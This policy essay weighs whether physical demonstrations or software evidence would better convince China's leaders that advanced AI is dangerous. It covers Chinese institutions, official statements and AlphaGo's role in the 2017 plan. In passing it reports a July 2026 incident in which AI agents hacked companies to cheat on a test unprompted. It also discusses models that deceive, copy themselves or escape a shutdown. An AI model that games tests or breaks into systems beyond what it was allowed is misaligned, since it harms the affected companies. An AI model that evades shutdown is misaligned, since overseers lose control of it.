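# What Would Convince China's Leaders That Advanced AI Is Dangerous: Physical Demonstrations and Software Evidence Compared

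## Who decides on AI in China and what they had said about its dangers by early 2026

The United States and China develop most of the world's most capable AI, and many proposals for slowing or jointly governing the technology need both countries to agree. For each side to be able to verify an agreement, both governments would have to hold back their own companies and let outsiders check that they had done so. Neither is likely to accept that unless its leaders believe that advanced AI endangers them as well as their rival. People disagree about what would convince China's leaders of this, and most of those debating it are outside China and want to persuade them.

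*Ahead of Beijing* (Kelly, Beall and Elmgren, 2026) recounts how the three American researchers travelled to China to argue that AI systems could slip out of human control, about two weeks before Donald Trump met Xi Jinping there in May 2026. Others have different views on what would persuade China's leaders. Some think that leaders who trained as engineers need to see effects in the physical world, some think that hacking and test results are enough, and some think that the form of the evidence matters less than who supplies it.

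A physical demonstration is a staged or documented event in which an AI system visibly affects something physical, such as a machine, a robot, a chemical or an organism. Software evidence exists only on computers and includes hacking, test results, records of how a model behaved, and mathematical proofs. A cyber demonstration is a type of software evidence in which an AI system finds or exploits weaknesses in computer systems. A warning shot is a real, unstaged incident that does limited harm but looks like a sign of worse to come. Misuse is harm done by people who use an AI system as a tool. Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its operators' intentions in a way they cannot stop or correct.

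### Who decides

Xi, the general secretary of the Chinese Communist Party, heads its top body, the seven-member Politburo Standing Committee. The full Politburo ranks below it and had 24 members in February 2025, according to *AI Safety in China #19*, a newsletter from Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety. The party leadership sets the direction, and the State Council, China's cabinet, turns it into plans and budgets through its ministries. Premier Li Qiang, the second-ranking member of the Standing Committee, leads the State Council. Outsiders do not know how far the other six members of the Standing Committee can change Xi's mind on a question like AI.

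Two other bodies matter for evidence of danger. The Ministry of State Security, the civilian intelligence service, reports to the leadership on threats to the state, so it would be a natural judge of any claim that rests on hacking. The Cyberspace Administration of China regulates the internet and has led on AI rules. Its 2023 measures require companies to register any public-facing model that could sway public opinion and to pass a security assessment before release (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*).

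Responsibility for AI in China is spread across several government bodies. *A Pragmatic Roadmap* (2026), a briefing on US-China AI safety talks by the Asia Society, an American policy institute, argues that neither government has a body with both the technical capacity to test models and authority over national security. The Foreign Ministry led the Chinese side at the two governments' first AI dialogue, in Geneva in May 2024, according to the Asia Society. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* reports that the science and industry ministries, the state planning commission and the Cyberspace Administration took part in a supporting role, and that Beijing seemed to treat the talks largely as a way to stabilize relations with Washington. A foreign team that shows its evidence to Chinese diplomats may therefore not reach anyone who can test it or who makes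 decisions about AI.

### How evidence reaches them

The most visible channel is the Politburo study session. According to the translator's notes in *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, the members meet roughly every six weeks to hear one or more outside experts lecture on a single subject, discuss it and listen to a speech by Xi. The sessions in October 2018 and April 2025 were devoted to AI. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society writes in DigiChina's *Forum* on the 2025 session that these meetings let experts inform the leaders and let Xi signal his preferences to industry and the bureaucracy. The state news agency Xinhua publishes a summary, which is good evidence of what Xi wants officials to hear but much weaker evidence of what persuaded him, because the lecture stays private.

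One hint is the choice of lecturer, who in April 2025 was Zheng Nanning, a professor at Xi'an Jiaotong University. Helen Toner of CSET describes him in the same forum as an old-school researcher in computer vision and pattern recognition, fields fairly distant from the large language models behind current systems. On 30 January 2026, when the Politburo studied "future industries", the lecturer was Yu Xiaohui of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state think tank, according to the readout translated in CSIS's *At the 24th collective study session of the CCP Politburo* (2026).

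CAICT, which belongs to the industry ministry, also tests models. In February 2026 it added self-awareness, deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields to its safety benchmark, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. A few months earlier it had examined fifteen Chinese code-writing models and rated two of them high risk. Zhang and colleagues note that it was worried, among other things, about how often people without training could get complete attack code from the models. So a Chinese institution with access to the Politburo already produces its own software evidence, though it is unknown whether Yu showed any of it to the members.

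Ideas also reach China's leaders through individual scholars. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) says that academics are often the main conduit for policy ideas in China. It singles out three people at Tsinghua University in Beijing: Andrew Yao, the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, to whom Xi has written a public letter of praise; Xue Lan, who advises the State Council; and Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs. Xue has lectured at study sessions three times, most recently in 2019 on emergency management, according to ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology. Company founders also have access to the leaders. Liang Wenfeng of the AI company DeepSeek met both Li and Xi within weeks of the model release that made the firm famous in January 2025.

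Ministries, think tanks and Xinhua journalists also write restricted briefings for senior officials, called *neican*, or "internal reference". These may matter more than anything public, and almost nobody outside the system sees them.

### Four claims that a demonstration might support

The claim that AI is dangerous is too vague to test. A demonstration could support any of four more specific claims, and Chinese officials or scientists had made each of them by early 2026.

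1. AI is powerful. In January 2026 Xi told officials that it was as transformative as the steam engine, electricity and the internet, the New York Times reported in an article that ran in The Star as *Move fast, but obey the rules* (2026).
2. People can do great harm with AI. Ma Zhaoxu, a vice minister of foreign affairs, warned the UN Security Council in September 2025 that terrorists could misuse it, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*.
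3. AI can act against its operators. In 2024 TC260, the national committee that writes cybersecurity standards, told companies to be cautious with any model able to deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself. Wasil and Durgin (2024) quote the passage in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*.
4. A superintelligence, meaning AI that is better than the best human experts in every field, could escape any government. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences told a People's Daily commentator that many of its thoughts and actions would be beyond human understanding and so harder to control, in an interview that appeared as China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026).

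The claims support different policies. A leader who accepts only that AI is powerful has a reason to build it faster. If the worry is misuse, the obvious response is to police users and restrict access to the best models, which a government can do at home without a treaty. Evidence that models disobey their operators might look like an engineering fault that Chinese laboratories could fix before American ones did. The fourth claim gives the strongest reason for a limit that also binds one's own country, because it implies that no state could safely own a superintelligence. It is also the hardest to demonstrate, since no superintelligence exists. A spectacular display meant as a warning about superintelligence may convince its audience only of the first claim, that AI is powerful.

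In China, scientists have spoken most plainly about claim 4. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in 2024, Yao said that humanity had found a way to make a new species far more powerful than itself, and that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated". Computer scientists at Peking University have written that an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in AI ability because AI systems do the work of improving AI, would end in catastrophe by default. Committees that write technical standards had stated claim 3 but not claim 4. In the texts available by early 2026, the top leaders spoke at length about AI's power and in general terms about its risks.

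### How to read the official vocabulary

The Chinese word *anquan* covers both "safety" and "security", so one translator may write "AI safety" where another writes "AI security". To an English reader, the first suggests systems that behave as intended, and the second suggests hackers and spies. DigiChina translated *anquan* as "secure" in the record of the 2018 session, CSET chose "safety" for the corresponding passage in 2025, and both translations are correct.

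"Controllable" (*kekong*) is just as ambiguous. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, writing in DigiChina's *Forum* on the World AI Conference of July 2026, notes that it may refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. The April 2025 readout uses the word in two of these senses. Xi wanted an "autonomously controllable" system of AI hardware and software, which Lingua Sinica's *Directing AI* interprets as independence from foreign suppliers. Later he called for the "safety, reliability, and controllability" of AI itself. Chinese writers also have no established definition of "loss of control" for AI and generally treat it as the opposite of control, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2026).

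The rules in force show more clearly what regulators had in mind. A 2025 standard from the Cyberspace Administration lists 31 safety and security risks, according to Alex Colville of the China Media Project, which studies Chinese official language. Violations of "core socialist values" come first, including content that undermines national unity. Developers must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and refresh it monthly. Colville argued against the view, which he attributes to Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment and Jack Clark of the AI company Anthropic, among others, that Chinese and Western ideas of AI safety are converging. His evidence establishes what companies must test for, but it does not refute Sheehan's narrower point that *anquan* in policy documents has begun to include catastrophic risks as well. Some of the texts below support his point.

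Enforcement shows the same mixture of motives. In 2023 officials dropped a draft rule that would have required all training data to meet censorship requirements, which would have delayed Chinese companies by months. But according to the New York Times article in The Star, regulators slowed approvals for self-driving technology after a crash in March 2025 killed three university students in a Xiaomi car in assisted-driving mode. This is one case of officials holding back an AI product after visible physical harm, but road deaths are familiar, and agencies already existed to deal with them.

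### The public record from 2023 to January 2026

Chinese officials were concerned about control before the current AI systems existed. In ethical norms published in 2021, the science ministry already asked that AI always stay under human control, as Singer and colleagues note. In October 2023, in the Global AI Governance Initiative, the government proposed testing AI systems according to their level of risk and backed discussions at the United Nations on an international institution to govern AI. It also asked for technology to be shared on open-source terms and for every country to share in the benefits, so the text is at least as much about access as about danger. Two weeks later, at a British summit, China signed the Bletchley Declaration alongside the United States and more than two dozen others. Its signatories acknowledged more explicitly the potential for "serious, even catastrophic,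 harm, either deliberate or unintentional" from the most advanced models. Because Britain drafted the declaration and many countries signed it, China's signature is only modest evidence that its leaders held this view.

In July 2024 the party's Third Plenum, the meeting that sets economic and social policy for the following years, adopted the goal of a system to supervise AI safety. The plenum listed this goal with public-safety matters such as pandemics and cybersecurity. Singer and colleagues found that an official explainer covered jobs, privacy and the norms of international relations.

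Xi and President Joe Biden agreed in November 2024 that AI should not control nuclear weapons. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* lists this among its signs of willingness to cooperate. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, campaigns for an international halt to superintelligence, so it has reason to look for hopeful signs. The agreement was the clearest commitment Xi had made on AI at that point, but it covers only one use of AI, does not limit the development of more capable systems, and includes no way to check compliance. Two months later Ding Xuexiang, a vice premier and member of the Standing Committee, told the World Economic Forum in Davos that reckless competition between countries over AI would produce a "gray rhino", an obvious and severe threat that everyone ignores.

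People hopeful about Beijing's intentions often cite two developments from February 2025. One was the launch of the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which its founders presented on the sidelines of the Paris AI summit as China's counterpart to the state AI safety institutes in Britain and the United States. It is a network whose members include Tsinghua, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, CAICT and a second think tank from the industry ministry. Its listed address and telephone number are Tsinghua's. The association represents China abroad and advises the government, but it does not test models itself, though some of its members do. Its leaders say that they have the government's support. Singer and colleagues find this credible but say the exact relationship is unclear. They suspect that Beijing backs the association more to gain a seat in international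 discussions than out of worry about catastrophe.

The other was a revised National Emergency Response Plan, which listed "artificial intelligence security" incidents for monitoring and prevention next to earthquakes and infectious diseases. Zhang and colleagues infer that the authorities are seriously considering AI catastrophes on the scale of a major natural disaster. The entry's place on the list supports this inference, but it is unclear from the list what sort of incident the planners had in mind. In September 2025, TC260 issued guidelines for putting emergency response into practice, which cover AI-generated cyberattacks, tampering with models and hidden backdoors. That month it also updated a separate, non-binding framework that already discussed weapons of mass destruction and loss of human control, adding "prevent loss of control" as a principle. Zhang and colleagues conclude that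 China's existing measures mainly address content and security harms.

At the Politburo session of 25 April 2025, Xi said that AI brings "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for technology monitoring, early warning and emergency response. No Chinese leader had called AI's risks "unprecedented" before, according to Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI, and a full paragraph on safety is unusual in such a short official summary. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment called Xi's remarks his most direct acknowledgement of the subject to date. But Xi named no particular risk. Toner noted that language models, AI agents and superintelligence were missing from the summary, even though the session came more than six years after the previous one on AI and during a boom in those things.

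ChinaTalk thought the passage on early warning might reflect CnAISDA's influence, because papers that the association had handed out in Paris proposed warning thresholds for AI systems that might pose catastrophic or existential risks. If that is right, Yao and Xue had persuaded the leadership with expert argument alone, without a demonstration. Wagner and Zhou offer a more ordinary explanation. Ethics guidelines from 2021 and the emergency plan of February 2025 already contained similar mechanisms, so Xi's drafters may have borrowed from existing government policy. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reported that late in 2025 a major state-affiliated think tank considered loss of control of artificial general intelligence (AI that roughly matches human ability in all areas). The think tank ranked the problem a medium-to-low priority because it thought the event unlikely in the near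 term.

Xi's warning of January 2026 is the most quoted statement from this period and the least well sourced. He addressed provincial and ministerial leaders at the Central Party School on 20 January. Tom's Hardware's *Xi Jinping calls AI 'epoch-making' as China's focus tightens on domestic tech* (2026) reported that he called AI an epoch-making transformation. Four days later, Xinhua disclosed that the balance between AI's development and its security risks had featured prominently, according to the research firm Trivium China. The New York Times, relying on state media, reported that Xi warned that AI must not "spiral out of control". Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #25* was more careful and attributed the mention of "loss of control" to state media coverage after the session.

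The phrase is missing from the version of the speech that the party journal *Qiushi* printed on 30 April, *在省部级主要领导干部学习贯彻党的二十届四中全会精神专题研讨班上的讲话* (Xi, 2026). In that version, Xi tells officials that AI has advanced development in many ways and has also brought "some potential hidden dangers" (*yixie qianzai yinhuan*). He gives AI as one of two examples of changing conditions, along with China's shrinking population. *Qiushi* often prints edited versions of Xi's speeches, so an editor may have cut the stronger words, but state media may equally have added them. Arcesati writes that Xi gave a warning in January at a Politburo session on future technologies in general, and counts his public speech of July 2026 as his first known reference to loss of control of AI in particular. In the published account of the January session, held on the 30th, Xi only asks officials to "guard against related risks".

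On 11 February Li Qiang chaired a State Council study session on AI. He called for a comprehensive push in innovation, industrial growth and application, Xinhua reported in *Chinese premier calls for comprehensive push in AI innovation, application* (2026).

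## The case for physical demonstrations and against relying on hacking

The economics blogger Noah Smith wrote that "we need to make CHINA properly scared" in *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* (Smith, 2026). He published the essay in September 2026, days after Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, called for a coordinated slowdown in AI progress.

One way to scare China's leaders would be to show them an AI system doing something in the physical world. Many of them were trained to judge machines and industrial processes, and they expect advanced AI to develop through contact with the physical world. A physical demonstration should therefore persuade them more than a software one. Different writers have argued for each of the two premises separately, but the conclusion is an inference, and much of its appeal comes from doubts about hacking, the obvious alternative.

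### Leaders who trained as engineers

An early version of the first step appears in the comments under *My Assessment of the Chinese AI Safety Community*, a 2023 forum post. The post argued that appeals to altruism on AI safety were "doomed to fail" in China. A Westerner who had done business there was more hopeful. The commenter wrote that most senior Chinese leaders were engineers, and that emotional arguments from Western intellectuals did not persuade them. In private, they readily discussed worries about safety, knock-on effects and complex systems if the argument rested on science, mathematics or engineering. The commenter also thought they were better than Western leaders at telling credible experts from the rest, but called this an opinion.

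This is one person's experience, and it concerns arguments, so a mathematical proof or a diagram of a control system would fit the commenter's description as well as a robot would. The case for physical demonstrations also depends on engineers trusting a working apparatus more than a description of one, which is plausible. Xi studied chemical engineering at Tsinghua, and chemical engineers learn to doubt a calculated yield until a pilot plant has produced it. Chinese staff could bring their own instruments to a physical demonstration, weigh the product, change the inputs and run the process again. Studies of leaders' education address the separate question of whether a degree still shapes what an official finds convincing decades later.

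### AI that learns from the physical world

Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab has made the fullest case for the second step. Most researchers at the leading American laboratories expect AI to reach human level by writing code and doing research on its own successors. Qian writes in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* (2026) that Chinese thinking converges instead on "human-level intelligence that requires physical-world interactions". This approach is usually called embodied AI, meaning AI in a robot, vehicle or other agent that senses its surroundings and acts on them.

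Qian describes a loop in which a model takes in text, images and other signals, then uses a "world model" to predict the result of an action. A robot performs the action, the result becomes a training signal, and the model adjusts and tries again. Zhang Peng, the chief executive of the AI company Z.ai, has described almost exactly this sequence. Wu Yongming of Alibaba argues that stored data can never complete this loop, because it contains only what people have already expressed. Zhang Bo, who pioneered the field at Tsinghua in the 1980s, believes AI must learn first from talking with people, then from acting in virtual worlds, and finally from acting in the physical world.

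China's leaders listen to some of these scientists. Andrew Yao, whom Xi has praised, says embodied AI is crucial for machines to understand the physical world. Zheng Nanning, who lectured to the Politburo in April 2025, sees artificial general intelligence (AGI) as machines that perceive, act in and adapt to the physical and social world. The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 lists embodied AI among a few fields to encourage, in the same sentence as exploring paths to AGI.

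This evidence doesn't show what the Standing Committee expects. Qian calls Beijing "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled" and thinks the state probably supports robots because China has a low birth rate and a shrinking workforce. Even the scientists and companies don't agree on a single path, according to Qian. Z.ai treats coding agents as central, and Yao still regards large models as the foundation for everything else.

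Chinese researchers use "embodied" broadly, applying it to virtual as well as physical systems, according to CSET's *China's Embodied AI*. DGAP, the German Council on Foreign Relations, describes the national effort in the same broad terms. In an interview in Geopolitechs' *What is AGI*, a leading Chinese scientist presents Tongtong, a simulated child whose world was at first a small room with some toys, as the first real AGI agent. A scientist who understands embodiment this way need not think that an event inside a computer is less real than one in a laboratory.

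Chinese companies have also moved toward self-improving AI. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute told Thompson (2026), in *How China Thinks About AI*, that he considers Chinese firms more committed to AGI and self-improving AI than most observers believe, though he admits this makes him an outlier. Two months later, the blogger jacquesthibs (2026) reported in *Trump on superintelligence* that Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, wanted its next model to be "fully self-training". Tencent's chief AI scientist had called self-improvement "a very plain idea".

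If the leaders do hold the embodied view, that is a stronger reason to use physical demonstrations than their education is, because the view affects how long they think they have before AI becomes dangerous. According to Qian, the Chinese loop takes much longer to close than the American one. A leader who believes in the Chinese loop could watch a language model outperform every programmer in China and still assume that dangerous AI needs many more years of robotics work. An AI system that designed and ran an unfamiliar physical process without help would challenge that assumption. Neither the commenter nor Qian draws this conclusion.

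A frightening robot demonstration might also lead officials to regulate robots and leave self-improving software alone, which would be dangerous if the main threat is an intelligence explosion. Qian warns that Chinese laboratories are building such software without describing it that way. In February 2026, MiniMax said that AI was writing 80 percent of its newly committed code. The state-backed Shanghai Innovation Institute claimed in 2025 that its system had discovered more than 100 new neural network designs in two days.

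### The effects are hard to see

A wrecked machine requires less interpretation than a stolen database. The database looks the same after the theft, so the leaders have to trust someone else's explanation of what the intruder did.

In *Escalation Firebreaks in the Cyber, Conventional, and Nuclear Domains* (2019), Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider studied the related question of whether people respond to the harm an attack does or to the means the attacker used. Schneider's 2018 slides for NSI, an American research company, describe the design. Members of the American public read about a cyber, conventional or nuclear attack on a US power plant that caused economic damage, deaths or nuclear fallout, which gave nine scenarios. The researchers then compared support for retaliatory air strikes. Respondents were less willing to back force after a cyberattack, even when they judged the harm to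 be about as great as after other attacks.

This gives the physical case some support, but respondents accepted that the two kinds of attack did comparable harm and simply wanted a weaker response to the cyberattack. For AI, this suggests that a cyber demonstration might convince an audience of the danger but move it less to act than a physical one would. It also raises a doubt about mixed demonstrations, in which an AI system hacks a controller and breaks a machine, because respondents discounted cyberattacks even when the attacks killed people. This is only indirect evidence about the Politburo, because the respondents were ordinary Americans deciding whether to bomb an attacker.

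Hacking can also have effects that everyone would notice. In September 2026 Calif, a small security company in California, published a simulated breach of WeChat, the app on which much of daily life in China depends, that its researchers had developed with the help of AI tools. Thorbecke (2026), in *AI Armageddon Looks Different From China*, called the demonstration "unnerving enough to keep Beijing officials up at night". That is a columnist's guess, but officials would understand what losing WeChat would mean without having it explained.

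Chinese leaders have also accepted at least one danger that they could not see directly. In *How China became climate-pilled*, Chan (2026) argues that Chinese policymakers genuinely believe in climate change and that the turning point came in the late 2000s. Officials can see floods and droughts, but the evidence that emissions are changing the climate comes from long series of measurements and computer models, which they have to take largely on scientists' word.

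### A person may be behind it

The traces that hacking leaves on computers rarely prove whether a person or an AI system chose each step. If an American company told Beijing that its model had broken into a network unaided, Chinese intelligence officers could easily explain the break-in as ordinary espionage by American hackers, or as misuse of a model that those hackers had guided.

Using robots does not remove this suspicion. Qian describes how local governments in China have paid for training camps where people steer hundreds of robots by remote control to generate data. Officials who know about those camps would ask whether a person was controlling the robots in a demonstration.

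Software is easier to check than a physical demonstration. Chinese engineers could put a model on their own machines, disconnect them from outside networks, set the task themselves and record every command. They could repeat the test a hundred times overnight, which is seldom possible in a chemistry laboratory. They could also use a Chinese model. Many of these are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run them, and The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) notes that Chinese developers promote them partly because cybersecurity teams can inspect and modify them. The objection therefore applies much more to a report of a hack that happened somewhere else than to a test the Chinese government runs itself.

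### Showing the method gives it away

A good intrusion often depends on a flaw the software's maker does not know about. Once an American team shows the flaw to Chinese officials, those officials can fix it, use it against someone else, or both. An article in War on the Rocks, an American defence publication, calls such techniques "perishable" and explains that states hide them so they will still work in wartime.

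In *Conceal or Reveal?* (2020), Brendan Rittenhouse Green and Austin Long describe this problem as a trade-off that applies to military secrets in general. If a state reveals a capability that depends on secrecy, its rivals can prepare countermeasures, but if it keeps quiet, they remain "unaware of, and unimpressed by, the real balance of power". Their earlier article, *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (2017), opens with the film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which the Soviet Union builds a device to deter any attack but has not yet told anyone that it exists.

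Most earlier scholars had concluded that states have little reason to reveal such capabilities. *Conceal or Reveal?* argues that this is not always true in long peacetime rivalries. States are more likely to reveal a capability they can duplicate, presumably because they lose less by giving one version away. They are also more likely to reveal one when they doubt that the rival can find a countermeasure.

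A single software flaw does not meet the second condition well, because the defender can usually fix it. Tencent, which owns WeChat, had already dealt with the weakness when Thorbecke wrote about it, so an official could reasonably have concluded that the matter was resolved.

An AI system's ability to find flaws meets both conditions much better. A system that has found one flaw can look for another, and repairing the first does not reduce that ability. A careful demonstrator would therefore use flaws that the software's maker had already fixed. It would be better still to ask the Chinese side to bring a program that no outsider had seen and let them watch the system search it. This would give away little that China could use and, more importantly, would show that repairs will not end the problem.

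Other kinds of exposure are harder to avoid. In *Clandestine Capabilities and Technological Diffusion Risks* (2020), David Allison and Stephen Herzog raised the risk that a technology will spread, in response to Green and Long. A rival who learns that something is possible has a reason to build it. Physical demonstrations carry the same risk, and some carry more of it. If an AI system directs the synthesis of a dangerous compound in front of an audience, the audience learns something about the synthesis that a software update can't remove.

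Green and Long also write about states that want their rivals to fear them. An American team trying to show Beijing that advanced AI is dangerous would have to make sure its demonstration did not look like an attempt to intimidate China.

### Hacking is an old threat

The United States and China have hacked each other for decades, so an AI system that hacks faster may look to Beijing like more of the same. There is some evidence that officials see it this way. On 13 September 2026 Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay on the dangers of AI. As Thorbecke summarizes it, Chen put threats to social stability first, such as deepfakes and influence operations. Cyber threats came second, and the concern there was that AI could make it much easier to harvest sensitive and personal information, which spies already do. Chen did not mention human extinction.

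In an interview with Thompson, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment suggests why hacking may not persuade China's leaders. He says Americans in the field interpret every safety incident in terms of whether AGI is close, while China "evaluates new pieces of evidence without the conclusion in mind". Its leaders think of AI mainly as something that improves many industries. If an AI system breaks into a company, an American researcher may see a step towards superintelligence, but a Chinese official who isn't thinking about AGI would see a cybersecurity problem for an existing ministry to handle.

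Research on cyber conflict suggests that governments and the public generally react calmly to hacking. The Monkey Cage's *Frankly, the United States is under attack* (2018) describes simulations in which players who took Beijing's role preferred to "wait and see". They gathered more intelligence and lobbied through diplomats instead of launching cyberattacks. In a survey of 800 people recruited online, about 52 percent chose to de-escalate, 30 percent chose a minor diplomatic or economic escalation, and 18 percent chose offensive action. Marks (2019), in *Hacking back may be less risky than we thought*, quoted Schneider's view that researchers increasingly agreed that cyberattacks were not unusually likely to escalate, and might be less likely to do so than other attacks. Role-players and online volunteers are weak evidence about how Chinese leaders would react. Players who chose to wait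 may also have been alarmed but seen no use in retaliating.

The familiarity of hacking has an advantage, though, because China's security services know roughly how many skilled people a serious intrusion takes, and for how long. If an AI system did the same work alone in an afternoon, they could compare that with their own experience. Very few people in any government know as well how long a robot or an automated laboratory should take to do its work. Physical harm can look familiar too, and there is no sign that anyone in Beijing took the Xiaomi crash as a warning about advanced AI.

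### The state could pull the plug

Lily Kuo of the New York Times wrote in September 2026 that researchers in Silicon Valley fear an AI that nobody can stop. Beijing's answer, she wrote, could be to "pull the plug, impose an internet blackout and haul in those responsible". The Straits Times ran her article in Singapore as *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026).

This confidence comes from experience. The party brought the internet under control after many foreigners had predicted it couldn't. During the pandemic it locked down whole cities and tracked hundreds of millions of people. Afra Wang, a journalist in Silicon Valley, told Kuo that the authorities can immediately cut a city's electricity or take the phone out of a person's hand. She asked how anyone could persuade a party with that much power in the physical world that AI inside a computer is frightening.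 Her remark, which the Ukrainian outlet ZN.UA included in its summary of the article, is the closest anyone has come to stating the conclusion of the case for physical demonstrations.

The "pull the plug" argument has several gaps. Officials would have to notice the problem first, and a capable system might hide it or copy itself elsewhere before they did. Beijing also cannot shut down data centres in Texas. Shutting down AI at home becomes more disruptive every year, because China's "AI+" programme aims to put AI into manufacturing, scientific research and much else, and a blackout would stop all of it. The pandemic, which officials cite as an example of their power over the physical world, is a mixed precedent. The virus, too, could copy itself, and the government gave up its lockdowns in December 2022 while it was spreading through Chinese cities faster than officials could contain it.

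Not everyone in Beijing relies on being able to unplug a dangerous AI. According to The Straits Times, Chinese policymakers have been preparing for some of the same risks that Anthropic's researchers warn about. On 16 November 2026, the party journal *Qiushi* warned that in an intelligence explosion AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. jacquesthibs reports that Sheehan called this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative publication, though some readers may take the warning as the journal's own view, and the article did not call for a slowdown.

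Wang's question can also count against physical demonstrations. If the party feels strongest in the physical world, it should feel best able to handle a threat like a dangerous robot, since soldiers can surround a robot and batteries run out. To shake this confidence, a demonstration would have to show something that survives being switched off in one place. Perhaps the only physical demonstration that could do that is one with a self-replicating organism, which would be far too dangerous to stage. Software evidence would address the point more safely, through a test in which a model copies itself to other machines on a sealed network.

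### A successful hack shows obedience

Suppose a team tells an AI system to break into a network and it succeeds. The audience learns that AI is powerful and that people could misuse it, but also sees the system follow instructions perfectly. A leader who sees this has good reason to want the system and has learned nothing new to suggest that it might turn on its owner.

*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) gives some grounds for this worry. It describes a wargame in which 580 players faced a crisis between nuclear powers. Players might have a cyber weapon against the enemy's nuclear command systems, a weakness in their own, or both. Fear of their own weakness did not push players into using nuclear weapons first. The researchers saw a greater danger in players who were overconfident about their cyber weapon and planned more aggressive attacks on the enemy's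 forces. A government that has just watched an AI system hack on command may likewise think first about how it could use such a system.

This is the most serious objection to staged hacking, but it applies equally to physical demonstrations. A robot that assembles a weapon on request, or a laboratory that makes a poison when someone asks for it, is also obeying. Both kinds of demonstration need to show a system doing something that its operators did not ask for and tried to prevent. Software has already provided examples. In the Hugging Face attack of July 2026, which Smith describes as a swarm of AI agents hacking companies to cheat on a test, nobody had told the agents to do it. Amodei gave the attack as one of two reasons he had grown more worried. A physical equivalent would be harder to arrange. It would also be easier to dismiss, because an engineer who sees a robot arm do something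 that nobody ordered will first think it has malfunctioned.

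## The case that software evidence is enough

Engineers who suspect a malfunction run the test again, and software is much easier to retest than a robot. This is the main reason to think software evidence could convince Beijing without a physical demonstration.

Chinese scientists can run the tests themselves on Chinese models, so nobody has to believe an American company. A ministry that doubts a result can ask a rival laboratory to repeat the work. Officials can also learn how often a model does something dangerous, which a single demonstration can't show them. If a small model does the dangerous thing in one trial out of ten and a large one does it in seven, they can see where the trend is heading before anyone gets hurt.

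Software has arguably influenced the Chinese state before. Outsiders most often credit a Go match played by the computer program AlphaGo with making Beijing take AI seriously.

### AlphaGo and the 2017 plan

Go is an ancient Chinese game with so many possible positions that, as late as 2014, experts thought computers would need another decade to beat the best players. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google-owned DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol by four games to one in Seoul. More than 280 million people in China watched, according to an opinion piece from the Hudson Institute, an American think tank.

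In May 2017, AlphaGo won all three games against Ke Jie, then the world's best Go player, in Wuzhen, eastern China. Google DeepMind had announced the event as a collaboration with the Chinese government and the China Go Association, but most of the country could not watch it. McDonald reported in *China blocks online broadcast of computer go match* (2017) that censors had blocked Google's stream. *Chinese fans trash blackout as Google AI wins again* (2017) quotes an order, widely shared online, that the games "may not be broadcast live in any form".

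The Hudson piece attributes the ban to fear of national humiliation, but the censors may have minded the publicity for Google more than the defeat. China already blocked most of Google's services, and one person in the Chinese media told Quartz that his publication was under orders not to mention Google's name at all.

On 20 July 2017 the State Council published its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The Hudson piece credits AlphaGo almost entirely and says that "the world changed" on the day of Ke Jie's second defeat. Two professors who had advised the government made a weaker claim, telling the New York Times that the Go defeats played a role in the plan, as Quartz reported that week. Elsa Kania, an American analyst of Chinese technology, likewise wrote in The Diplomat's *China's AI Agenda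 Advances* (2018) that the Seoul match had helped bring about the decision to draft a plan.

The order of events shows how much credit AlphaGo deserves for the plan. Wu Fei, a computer scientist at Zhejiang University, described the plan's origins in slides for a January 2019 workshop. The slides centre on Pan Yunhe, a senior member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering. *Dean Feng was elected as the expert of the compilation group* (2016), a Fudan University notice from the time, gives the date of the September meeting.

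| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 2015 | Pan Yunhe and two other academy members discuss "AI 2.0" |
| 21 December 2015 | The academy approves a strategic study under Pan Yunhe |
| 9–15 March 2016 | AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol |
| 22 March 2016 | The study begins, and its members decide to ask the leadership for a national programme |
| Mid-May 2016 | They send up the proposal |
| 17 July 2016 | They hear the central leaders' written instructions on it |
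| 1 September 2016 | An expert committee meets to plan a strategy to 2030 |
| 23–27 May 2017 | AlphaGo beats Ke Jie |
| July 2017 | The State Council publishes the plan, after the cabinet and the Politburo Standing Committee have reviewed it |

The match against Ke Jie came too late to have caused the plan. The experts had been at work for more than eight months, and the State Council's notice is dated 8 July, only six weeks after the last game.

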